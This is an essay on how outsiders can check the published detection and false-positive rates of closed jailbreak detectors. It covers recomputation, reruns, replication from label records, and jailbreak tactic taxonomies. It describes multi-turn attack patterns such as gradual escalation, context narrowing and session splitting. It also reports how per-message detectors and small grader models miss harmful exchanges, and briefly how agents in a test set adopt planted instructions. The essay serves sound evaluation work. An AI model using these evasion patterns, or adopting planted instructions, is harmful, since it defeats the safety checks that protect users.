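# Reproducing the results of closed jailbreak detectors without the original attacks

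## Closed jailbreak detectors and the attacks that are not published

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. AI companies use safety filters to detect jailbreak attempts, and they publish figures on how many the filters catch. They usually keep the workings of the filters secret, and often the test attacks too, since working attacks are risky to share. People outside the company therefore have little with which to check the figures.

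In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results for a detection method called self-assessment. After each reply, Claude follows a short added instruction to judge whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how high a priority it should have for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the method on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier, a language model that sorts conversations by following written instructions. Self-assessment picked out 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations flagged by mistake, was 1%. Only Anthropic has the conversations and the stronger classifier.

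The 78% is the method's rate of agreement with another, stronger private classifier, not the share of harmful conversations it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment then catches 624 of those 800. It might catch none of the remaining 200, or all of them, so it catches somewhere between 62% and 82% of the harmful conversations. Reporting the comparison is reasonable, because nobody can label a company's whole traffic by hand and a better classifier is a sensible standard. But an outsider would need that classifier as well as the conversations to reproduce the figure.

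Another example is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's blocking filters. It reports that the filters refused 0.05% of production traffic (live conversations with real users), compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Only someone with access to that traffic can recount the refusals.

### Detectors, attacks and the two rates

A detector here is a safety filter that reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and decides whether to flag it as a jailbreak attempt. A detector is closed if the company keeps its code and training data private, so outsiders can at most send it text and perhaps see a verdict. Self-assessment is somewhat broader, since it looks for harmful requests whether or not anyone has disguised them, but checking it presents the same difficulty.

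The payload of an attack is its text, not a description of it. A single-turn attack puts the whole payload into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads it over several and often begins with something innocent. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, in its advice on test design, cautions that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Similarly, a detector that checks each message separately can let through every step of an attack that would be obvious to anyone reading the whole exchange.

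Measuring a detector's performance also requires a definition of an attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), an open benchmark of attacks and defences, defines jailbreaking by its success. Given a harmful goal $G$, the attacker searches for a prompt $P$ such that a judge finds that the model's answer to $P$ fulfils $G$. A jailbreak detector, however, has to deal with attempts, including those that the model would have refused anyway. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides a test set for a neighbouring problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent will read. Its main detection task counts attacks that the agent resisted as negatives, together with harmless material. Flagging a resisted attack is therefore a false positive in that task, though it would be a true positive if attempts counted as attacks.

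With that settled, two rates describe a detector's performance on a test. Here is an invented one with 50 attacks and 200 harmless items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless items | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 4 out of 200, or 2%. Each rate uses one row, so a tester who doubles the number of harmless items of the same kind should expect both rates to stay the same. Overall accuracy (236 correct verdicts out of 250, or 94.4%) would change, because it depends on how many items of each sort the tester included.

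In preliminary tests on synthetic data, Anthropic found that its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons had a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were therefore missed weapons queries. These were 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of the whole test, so weapons queries made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). The accuracy figure applies only to that mixture, and Anthropic itself points out that conversations about nuclear matters are rare in real use. An outsider can calculate the test's proportions without seeing any prompts, but cannot determine from these figures how difficult the questions were.

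The difficulty of the harmless items matters too. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to outline a fake charity for personal gain is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A detector that reacts to keywords will wrongly flag the second request, but it might do well on ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone asks about charity fraud. Two testers can therefore honestly report very different false-positive rates for the same detector.

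### What an outsider can see

Sometimes outsiders can't see any of a detector's results. Self-assessment has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* says it passively flags conversations for later review, without blocking anything or showing users its assessments. Someone could send Claude a thousand carefully built attacks and not learn whether any had been flagged.

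Other detectors reveal whether they flagged a prompt because flagging it has a visible effect. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes an example from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the writer asked the model "What is protein?", the safety filter handed the conversation to a less capable model. The article also reports that Anthropic had at first planned to degrade answers silently when a request seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models, but switched to a visible downgrade after an outcry. Whether outsiders can see a detector's verdict can therefore depend on company policy, which the company can change within a week.

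Even when testers can see a verdict, they may find it hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them. Refusals can also come from different sources. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a new safety index that separates refusals by the API (the interface through which programs reach the model) from refusals by the model. A tester who counts the two together will credit the detector with the model's good behaviour. The visible verdict may also be the last of several. Anthropic has described a two-stage design in which a filter that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The user never notices when the second filter overrules a false alarm from the first.

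The most informative output is a score, a number that the operator compares with a threshold. WhyLabs' *Misuse Ruleset*, a vendor's documentation for a filter against off-topic use of chatbots, describes overall scores for the prompt and for the response. With scores, but not with a yes-or-no output, an outsider can tell a near miss from a complete one and work out what the rates would have been at a different threshold.

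Other arrangements are only partly closed. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a monitoring service that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. Customers receive the harm category and the identifiers of flagged transcripts, but only for their own traffic.

A tester can start measuring a detector's false-positive rate with only yes-or-no answers, because harmless questions are easy to find. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 put questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to Claude Fable 5 and counted how many the filter blocked. Anyone can repeat this test, but its result is weak evidence of the false-positive rate on live traffic. The detection rate is harder to measure because a tester needs attacks, which the company has withheld.

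### Three obstacles from 2024

As early as 2024, Chao and colleagues wrote that many papers on jailbreaking were impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their adversarial prompts, used closed-source code, or relied on proprietary services that kept changing. They were describing research on attacks and defences in general. All three obstacles remain in 2026 for AI companies' closed detectors, though some have changed form.

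Withheld prompts have become less of a problem in open research, partly because JailbreakBench set up a public repository of prompts, responses and verdicts, but they remain a problem in company tests. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties (paid contests to break its filters) against its biological-weapons classifiers and compared the entries with the output of an automated attack system. Anthropic reports that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings of question and classifier. It has promised a fuller account, but until that appears, outsiders have only the reported result.

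The companies still usually keep the code for their own detectors closed. In a 2025 study of cheaper detectors, Anthropic withheld the architecture of its largest model and the true costs of its methods "for commercial reasons". Anyone can test open filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, but the results are not evidence about another company's filter.

The third obstacle, that detectors change over time, has if anything grown. The filter that flagged "What is protein?" let the same question through days later. The bug-bounty comparison covered three generations of production classifiers, so two outsiders who ran the same test a few months apart might well have tested different detectors. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attack papers into runnable code, adds that attacks also change quickly, and that results depend on small choices in how the tester runs the model and decides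 what counts as a refusal.

### Why companies keep payloads back, and what it costs

The obvious reason to keep an attack secret is that anyone can paste it into a chat window without understanding why it works. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hesitated to release their prompts for fear of misuse. In a redacted 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic lists information that could help threat actors among its reasons for cutting material, along with proprietary information, which is a separate concern from misuse. The misuse argument is strong for attacks that still work and whose answers would be dangerous, but much weaker for old attacks that every current filter catches.

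A second reason to withhold payloads is that developers can train on them once they are public. Chao and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit for defence, since the prompts can serve as a starting set for training models to resist attacks. But a detector that has learned the test items will do well on them, and its score will no longer measure how well it would handle new attacks. A company that wants to use the same test next year therefore has a legitimate reason to keep it private.

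But secrecy also hides bad results, which buyers would presumably want to know about. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial filters with attacks from three jailbreak families and questions from eleven categories of harm. Some detection rates were close to zero, even for harmful questions asked directly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether the question was harmful worked much better. The testers had no access to the leading AI companies' monitoring systems, so the findings can't show whether those are better.

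Some failures, such as a detector being switched off, would not show up in any test of its accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it, and the company's own review found no clearly concerning misuse.

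A developer can get round this dilemma by giving the attacks to an outside evaluator in confidence, but everyone else must then take the evaluator's word for the results. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that the wider community could not corroborate the results of such evaluations, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Documented settings are of limited use, though, to a second tester who does not have the attacks.

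### Checking a rate from descriptions

A company could also publish a label record for each attack, which would leave out the payload but describe features such as the order of moves in the conversation, the number of phases and the tactics. An outsider with query access could write new attacks to fit the records, send them to the detector and compare the resulting rate with the published one. This check would fail for self-assessment, because outsiders see no verdict. For a detector that returns a yes or no, whether the check works depends on how much of what makes an attack detectable is preserved in its description.

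Detector reports that offer exactly this arrangement appear to be very rare, if any exist. The closest case is probably the nuclear classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, spent a year attacking Claude and drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations. Anthropic then used synthetic prompts based on the list to train and test the detector. The test items were therefore made from descriptions, but Anthropic did the testing itself. Using the same list for both training and testing also probably inflated the result.

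In AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain released the full texts of 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, with a label on every step. Nobody has to reconstruct this corpus, but the results suggest how much a reconstruction can depend on an accurate description of the attacks. A simple detector that looked only at surface features caught 55.4% of the attacks overall. It caught 88.0% of those in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal and kept it, 23.1% of those in which the agent acted on the planted instruction only after a delay, and 8.2% of those in which it strayed briefly and then returned to its task. Someone who rebuilt the corpus with the wrong mixture of these three patterns could get almost any detection rate between 8% and 88% with the same detector.

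## Recomputing, rerunning and replicating a result

An outsider who writes new attacks from label records and sends them to the detector replicates the company's test. Someone with better access could also recompute the company's result or rerun its test, and these checks catch different errors.

### Three checks on a detection rate

Suppose a company tests a detector on a set of attacks, records a verdict for each one, and publishes the detection rate. Others could check that rate in three ways.

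| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Calculates the rate again from the recorded verdicts | The record of verdicts | Mistakes in the arithmetic |
| Rerun | Sends the same attacks to the detector again and compares the new verdicts with the recorded ones | The record, the payloads and access to the detector | Verdicts that the company misreported, or that vary from run to run |
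| Replication | Sends new attacks of the same kind to the detector and compares the rates | A description of the attacks and access to the detector | A rate that depends on the particular attacks |

The same checks work for the false-positive rate, with harmless items in place of attacks.

Even simple recomputation can find real mistakes. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies attacks that plant an instruction in an AI agent's stored memory, and a detector that looks for them in the log of the agent's actions. Earlier drafts gave the detector's average score as 0.12 for one group of 28 successful attacks and 1.000 for another group of 12. Those figures imply an average of 0.384 for all 40, but the stored results gave 0.491. Leong went back to the session records and got 0.280 and 0.983, which do average 0.491 across the 40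 attacks. Readers could have found the inconsistency by arithmetic, but the session records were needed to determine which figures were wrong.

In a rerun, the tester should compare verdicts one by one, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 900 chatbot responses to jailbreak attempts three times. Its three verdicts disagreed on 12.1% of the responses, but the share judged to comply with the harmful request stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%.

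Leong also gives an example of a figure that holds up when recomputed but is little evidence of how a detector handles new attacks. The detector reduces each session to 19 features, such as how often the agent searched its memory. The 2,520 sessions produced only 22 different combinations of feature values. Leong repeatedly trained the detector on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest, and it separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly. But 2,517 of the 2,520 sessions had the same feature values as a session in the training data, and a simple lookup table of the combinations did just as well. To find out how the detector handles an attack that produces different feature values, somebody would have to run new attacks.

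An outsider with label records and query access can attempt a replication but not a recomputation or a rerun. A company could make recomputation possible by adding the detector's verdict to each label record. It might reasonably hesitate, since attackers would also learn which tactics get through from a list marked "flagged" or "missed".

Other fields use different words for these checks, and not consistently. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, used the two words roughly the other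 way round until it swapped them in 2020. A recomputation clearly tests reproducibility in the National Academies' sense. A rerun is harder to classify, because it produces new verdicts on old attacks.

### What a replication may change

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim. They call the common definition, repeating a study's procedure to see whether the finding recurs, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Their standard is hard to meet with rebuilt attacks. If the company can dismiss every unwelcome result by saying that the outsider's attacks were unlike its own, the test is not a replication. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what makes two sets of attacks equivalent.

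They also need to settle which parts of the test the outsider may change. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposes a general answer, the resampling account, in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). An experimenter treats some components of an experiment as fixed and others as random, meaning that the particular instances stand in for a larger population. In a typical psychology experiment, the participants are random because they represent a wider group, while the task they perform is fixed. A replication draws new instances of the random components and keeps the fixed ones the same. Its purpose is only to assess whether the original experiment was reliable.

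Machery developed the account in response to a dispute in psychology. Psychologists distinguish direct replications, which repeat the original procedure closely, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea by a different procedure. They argue about which are more valuable. Machery thinks the notion of a conceptual replication is confused and that psychologists should drop the argument. A study that changes a fixed component may be worth doing, but it extends the original experiment rather than replicating it.

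In a test of a jailbreak detector, the attacks and the harmless items are the random components, and a new corpus is a fresh sample of both. The detector and its decision rule (the threshold, and whether one flagged turn flags the whole conversation) have to stay fixed. The mixture of attack types does too, because a different mixture would be a sample from a different population. For multi-turn attacks, the model that supplies the other half of the conversation also has to stay fixed, which testers could easily overlook. If a different model writes the replies, a detector that takes whole exchanges as input will receive different text.

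Some changes are harmless. *What is a replication*, a chapter from an online textbook, gives the example of room temperature, which hardly matters in many experiments but can turn a sensitive chemical reaction into a different experiment. For a detector, the time of day probably makes little difference, unless the company updated the filter between runs.

Whether the attacks count as random also depends on what the company claims. If it says the detector caught 80% of the attacks in its test set, the claim is about those attacks, and only a recomputation or a rerun can check it. Most buyers care about the broader claim that the detector catches 80% of attacks of these kinds. That claim treats the test attacks as a sample, so an outsider can test it with new attacks.

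Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery's account is too restrictive about the generalisations a replication can support, and mistaken about how random sampling relates to generalising. Jailbreaks illustrate the problem, because nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks from which to draw at random. The company's testers wrote the attacks they could think of, and the outsider will write others. If conclusions beyond the tested attacks required random sampling, a replication with rebuilt attacks would support hardly any.

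A defender of Machery's account can reply that it depends only on which components the experimenter treats as random, and that checking reliability is a modest aim. Someone who checks a published rate of 80% wants to know whether another set of such attacks also gives about 80%, not whether the detector will catch next year's jailbreaks. This seems right, but calling the new attacks a random component doesn't show that they are like the old ones. The outsider still has to show that by other means.

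### The independence ladder

Verifying a detector's results can mean redoing more or less of the original work. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) ranks checks on an "independence ladder" by how independent they are of the original calculation.

Corll's subject is attacks on AI agents in which the attacker spreads the malicious instructions over many steps, so that no single step looks suspicious. A detector gives each step $t$ a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.50. Corll tests whether adding up mildly raised scores catches attacks that stay below this threshold. The running total is

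$$g_0 = 0, \qquad g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k),$$

where $k$ is the median score of harmless steps, about 0.437. The highest total reached during a run is called its persistence. For example, three consecutive steps with scores of 0.47, 0.49 and 0.46 would each escape the alarm, but together they raise the total from zero to 0.109. A step that scores below $k$ lowers it again.

Corll applied this to 9 attack runs and 40 harmless ones. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half. The AUC was 0.766 for single steps and 0.858 for persistence. But Corll had replaced part of the detector during the project, and the old version's AUC for persistence was 0.814. A reader could reasonably ask whether all the published numbers came from the same detector.

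The lowest level of verification is data-path independence, in which a verifying program recalculates every figure from the per-step scores rather than from the reported summary. This catches copying errors and figures that have no data behind them. It does not catch a mistake in the calculation method if the verifying program contains the same mistake.

Algorithmic independence deals with that problem. Two reimplementations matched all four AUCs and the value of $k$ to six decimal places. Both were written from a mathematical description alone, without seeing the original code or the expected answers. Corll gives less weight to another in-house version, written after reading the original code, because it could easily have copied a bug from that code.

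Readers can do a little of this checking themselves. Pairing each of the 9 attack runs with each of the 40 harmless runs gives 360 pairs, so each AUC for whole runs has to be a whole or half number divided by 360. The persistence figure, 0.858333, is 309/360. Another figure, 0.656944, is 236.5/360. The half can arise only if the program counts each tied pair as half, and 125 of the 360 pairs were tied. All three implementations produced this figure, so they must have treated ties in the same way.

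Corll concludes more generally that agreement between programs tests only the parts of the calculation that the data required. Starting the running total at $-k$ instead of zero would have changed the persistence of 26 of the 49 runs, so the data tested the starting value. They did not test whether the programs put the steps in the right order, because the records were already sorted. They also did not test how the programs find the median of an even number of scores, because there was an odd number of them. Corll built small artificial data sets for these two cases, and the programs agreed on them as well.

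All of this is recomputation. The verifying programs never ran the detector, so they used its scores unchecked, as Corll acknowledges. If someone had fed the detector the wrong text, both reimplementations would have reproduced the resulting figures to six decimal places, and only a rerun could have revealed the error. Recomputation also adds no evidence about other attacks, and there were only nine here. Corll separately warns against counting repeated runs of one task as independent evidence.

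Corll withholds the records that contain the text of the runs, but proposes releasing a scores-only version if the benchmark's licence allows it. Each row would give the run's identifier, whether the run was an attack, and the step's position and score. Anyone could recompute the main figures from these rows without seeing the attacks. A company could publish the same kind of record for a closed detector. This would be better than publishing only a percentage, although outsiders would still have to trust the scores.

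### What file hashes pin down

Corll narrows this gap by recording the detector's encoder, the version of the code, and hashes of some of the files. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file gives a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

A company that tests its detector on secret attacks can publish a hash of the attack corpus without revealing the corpus. If it later gives the corpus to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not replaced difficult attacks with easier ones. Publishing a hash of the score record similarly lets an auditor detect any later change to the scores.

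Hashes can also help show what came first. Corll reports committing the criterion for accepting the new detector component to version control on 7 June 2026, three days before the component existed. If that date is right, nobody could have chosen the criterion to suit the component's results. But a commit's date comes from the committer's computer, which the committer can set to any date. To convince a sceptic, Corll would need to have given the hash to someone else at the time.

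A hash can't show that the scores are genuine. If a company invents fifty verdicts, saves them in a file and publishes the hash, the file will match. So will a file of real verdicts from a detector that someone accidentally ran at the wrong threshold. Hashing the detector and the attacks as well as the scores doesn't help, because three matching files don't prove that this detector produced these scores from these attacks. To check that, somebody has to run the detector on the attacks. Anyone with the files can do this if the detector is open, but if it is closed, only the company or someone it gives access to can.

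### Reproducible and wrong

Everyone who recomputes a result from genuine records can also get the same wrong answer. Bin Safi's study is about graders, language models that read a chatbot's response to a jailbreak attempt and decide whether the attempt succeeded. Detectors have a different job, but tests of detectors may also use graders, for instance to select attacks that worked.

Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published types of disguise and put the 900 prompts to two chatbots. Eight graders, all following the same written instructions, labelled every response as refusing, evasive, complying or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, labelled 9 of the first chatbot's 900 responses as complying, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b labelled 223 as complying. For the second chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses as complying, while Claude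 Opus 5 labelled 179.

The usual safeguards would not have caught this. Researchers like small graders because their weights never change, and Bin Safi ran them without random sampling, so they should give the same labels every time. Even when Bin Safi switched to random sampling and took three votes, no small grader's count of complying responses changed by more than three. Checking agreement with a stronger grader would not have protected against it either. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference grader, on 78.0% of the second chatbot's responses. But the reference grader labelled 644 of the 900 responses as refusals, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it 71.6% of the time.

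Llama-3.1-8B misclassified all 128 responses that the reference grader counted as complying, labelling 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. The instructions defined an evasive response partly by its style, such as fiction, role play or an educational overview, and several of the disguises call for answers in exactly those styles. Bin Safi suggests that the small graders reacted to the style and missed the harmful content. This explanation fits the data, but changing the graders' instructions would test it better.

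Bin Safi had no set of correct answers, but human labels suggest that the small graders were wrong, not the large ones. Four annotators labelled a sample, and their labels imply that 27.1% of the first chatbot's responses and 28.2% of the second's complied, which is higher than the reference grader's figures for the same items. The effective sample sizes after weighting were only 59 and 33 responses, so these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more, but they are still far above 1% or zero. The twentyfold gap doesn't apply to every small grader. Qwen3-8B's figure for the first chatbot was 7.1%, which is too low by a factor of three or four if the largest count is right.

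Bin Safi released item identifiers, labels, votes, the grading instructions and the code, but restricted access to the responses. Anyone can rebuild every table and figure in under a minute, but outsiders cannot read the responses to judge whether they complied. The released labels are still far more useful than a single rate. A count of 180 evasive responses and no complying ones is a reason for suspicion, and the comparison with other graders makes it a strong one. Bin Safi recommends that researchers always publish these counts, since doing so takes no extra work.

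The labels in a record may also have been revised. After Claude Opus 5's initial labelling, Bin Safi made three decisions about how to treat borderline cases and reconcile separate labelling sessions. Together they raised the share of responses that did not count as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%. Bin Safi discloses this, but someone who recomputed the rate from the final labels alone would have got 58.7% without learning that it had changed.

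The choice of grader could change the corpus used to test a detector. A tester who kept only successful attacks would have 9 conversations from the first chatbot with Llama-3.1-8B as grader, and 223 with gpt-oss-20b. Two testers using different graders could each publish accurate detection rates, but the rates might not be comparable.

### A result withdrawn for lack of records

Leong's paper contains the reverse case, a result that may well be right but that nobody can check. Earlier versions reported that the memory-poisoning detector, tested on agents that used newer commercial models, caught 365 of 405 attacks (90.1%) and wrongly flagged 129 of 560 other sessions (23.0%). The percentages match the counts. But when Leong looked for the data behind the counts, the released files included no script that produced them, no file that contained them, and no results file that named the two models,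 o3-mini and o4-mini.

Leong says the reason for withdrawing the result is "not that we believe them wrong; it is that we cannot show they are ...". Two earlier drafts kept the figures in some form while admitting problems with the records. Leong now rejects that approach, arguing that a warning doesn't make an uncheckable number usable as evidence. The rule seems good, though Leong applies it less strictly to two pilot tests of 20 sessions each. Their raw logs are also missing, but they remain in the paper with a notice because no main claim depends on them.

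The same revision also reversed the paper's advice on using the detector, because Leong had found that it often mistakes harmless sessions for attacks, with false-positive rates between 24.7% and 57.6% across 13 models. That evidence showed that a claim was wrong, whereas the 90.1% figure was dropped only because its evidence was missing.

A replication could still support the 90.1% figure without the missing original records. If new attacks of the same kind gave a rate close to 90%, that would be evidence that the detector performs about as well as reported.

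## What sequence labels, phase counts and tactic taxonomies record

An outsider who wants to write new attacks of the same kind as a company's has to learn that kind from the company's label records. There seems to be no standard format for these records, but a company could take its labels from one of the several jailbreak taxonomies that researchers have built for other purposes.

### An invented label record

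Suppose a company describes one of its test attacks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | 17 |
| Base request | 5 |
| Harm topic | Fraud |
| Sequence | Harmless opening, narrowing, request |
| Phase count | 3 |
| User messages in each phase | 3, 2, 1 |
| Tactics | Research pretext, appeal to authority |
| Conversations | 1 |

The base request is the harmful request that the attacker wants answered. Testers often make several attacks from the same base request, and the number lets outsiders see which attacks share a request without revealing it.

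MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, separates the harm topic (what the attacker wants) from the tactics (how the attacker tries to get it) in its taxonomy of jailbreaks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain that attackers can use one tactic for many harmful ends and many tactics for the same end. They criticise older schemes that sort attacks by harm alone, because those schemes put very different methods under one label.

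A phase is a stage of the attack with its own aim, and it may take several turns. The imaginary attacker spends three messages on harmless questions, two on questions closer to the fraud, and one on the request itself. A program can count the messages, but somebody has to read the conversation to judge where the aim changes.

The number of turns in an attack depends on how a turn is defined. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) counts every message as a turn, including the chatbot's. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, counts a message and its reply as one turn. Attack 17 therefore has 12 turns by the first definition and 6 by the second, if the chatbot answers every message. An outsider who used the wrong definition would write attacks half or twice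 as long as the originals.

A sequence label gives the order of the moves, which a list of tactics does not. Hu and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that each combine a harmless discussion with one harmful message. In "sudden adversarial insertion", the harmful message appears at a random late point in the conversation. In "context narrowing", it comes last and asks the chatbot to turn the preceding discussion into something harmful. A detector that checks each message separately has a fair chance of catching the insertion but could easily miss the narrowing, whose last message may look harmless on its own.

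The record for attack 17 omits the wording, the language, the length of the messages, how well the attacker disguised the purpose, and whether the attack worked. Two outsiders could both follow it correctly, with one writing six short English messages whose purpose is obvious by the fourth and the other writing six long Italian messages that hide their purpose until the end. The same detector might flag only one of these attacks. The company could add language and length to the record at little risk. Strength of disguise is harder to add because there is no agreed scale for it.

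Whether an attack worked depends on how a study defines success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sometimes could not reproduce the success rates that papers had reported for their attacks, which they attribute partly to differing definitions. Some studies count any answer that isn't an outright refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others count only an answer that fulfils the harmful request. Hu and colleagues' benchmark combines existing datasets and keeps each one's definition of "jailbreak", so the label can mean an attempt in one part and a success in another.

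### Five taxonomies and their purposes

The tactics in a record should come from a list that defines each one, or outsiders will have to guess what a label like "research pretext" covers. Five published taxonomies show how much such lists differ.

The oldest dates from 2024, when the data company Scale AI paid experienced red teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) to break defended models through conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues published 537 successful attacks, each labeled with one of seven tactics from a list they had developed during the company's commercial work. Each attack also has the time it took, the model's randomness setting and the red teamer's comment on how they designed it. Scale AI removed the chatbot's replies and some sensitive attacks, and researchers can apply for access to the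 removed material.

Forty-eight students attacked an Italian language model in two-hour sessions at Sapienza University of Rome. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues, most of them in Italian. Their taxonomy groups 31 techniques, some with further subdivisions, into seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation.

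MLCommons needed a taxonomy to choose attacks for its benchmark, which measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit into one message.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that existing benchmarks fail to test. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers, reduced these to 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted them into a taxonomy with 507 leaves (lowest-level categories). They added 106 of the leaves for attacks that none of the papers mentioned.

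Li, Wulianghai and colleagues published their survey in August 2026. They classify multi-turn attacks by how the attacker organises the harmful intent, and distinguish four dimensions:

- dialogue escalation, in which the attacker leads the conversation step by step towards the goal
- strategy refinement, in which the attacker keeps the goal and revises the approach after seeing the replies
- trajectory branching, in which the attacker pursues several lines of conversation and uses what one reveals in the others
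- session splitting, in which the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and puts the answers together elsewhere

| Taxonomy | Purpose | What it classifies | Size | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | Describe human attacks | Conversations | 7 tactics | One, the dominant tactic |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Label a dataset and improve detection | Conversations | 7 families, 31 techniques | All that apply |
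| Maple, Yucel and colleagues | Choose benchmark attacks and report results | Single-message attacks | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 leaves | One leaf, for the dominant mechanism |
| Iyer and colleagues | Find gaps in benchmarks | Attacks described in papers | 507 leaves | One leaf |
| Li, Wulianghai and colleagues | Explain how multi-turn attacks work and where they become visible | Attack methods | 4 dimensions | All that are essential to the method |

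The taxonomies in the last two rows classify methods, and one method can produce thousands of different conversations. A company could still use their terms, but it would have to label each attack individually.

Some lists also mix tactics with sequences of moves. One of Scale AI's seven tactics, "Hidden Intention Streamline", is a series of messages that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request. Another, "Obfuscation", can take place within a single message. A conversation that uses both can get only one of the labels.

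Hu and colleagues have the same difficulty with the 48,339 attacks they used to train their detector. About half are classified by tactic, as "framing and disguise", and 4,986 by order, as "gradual escalation". An attacker who poses as a journalist and escalates gradually fits both categories. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues avoid such overlaps by requiring each subdivision of a category to use a single criterion. Separate fields for sequence and tactic in a label record have much the same effect.

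### Attacks that don't fit one label

Combinations of tactics are common. In the Rome dataset, the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, but at most 1,254 dialogues used any of them, an average of at least 1.8 families per dialogue. Limiting annotators to one family per dialogue would have removed at least 1,042 labels, or 45% of the total. An outsider working from the remaining labels would write attacks with one tactic where the originals combined two or three. The rebuilt attacks might be easier or harder to detect than the originals, even though every label was correct.

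Scale AI's red teamers had to choose a dominant tactic for each attack, and they knew what they had intended. MLCommons also labels attacks by their dominant mechanism, but Maple, Tapwal and colleagues leave out attacks in which no mechanism clearly dominates. This makes two people more likely to assign the same label, but it also removes the most thoroughly mixed attacks from the corpus, and real attackers have no reason to avoid those.

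Li, Wulianghai and colleagues allow several labels, but only for features essential to the attack. For example, an attack counts as trajectory branching if information from several trajectories guides the attacker's later choices, but not if the attacker only writes several independent prompts and tries them all. The rule is sensible, but an annotator may be unable to apply it to a transcript, because the successful branch can look like an ordinary conversation and only the person who ran the attack knows about the others. It is probably best for label records to list every essential tactic and mark the dominant one, since that would suit users of either rule.

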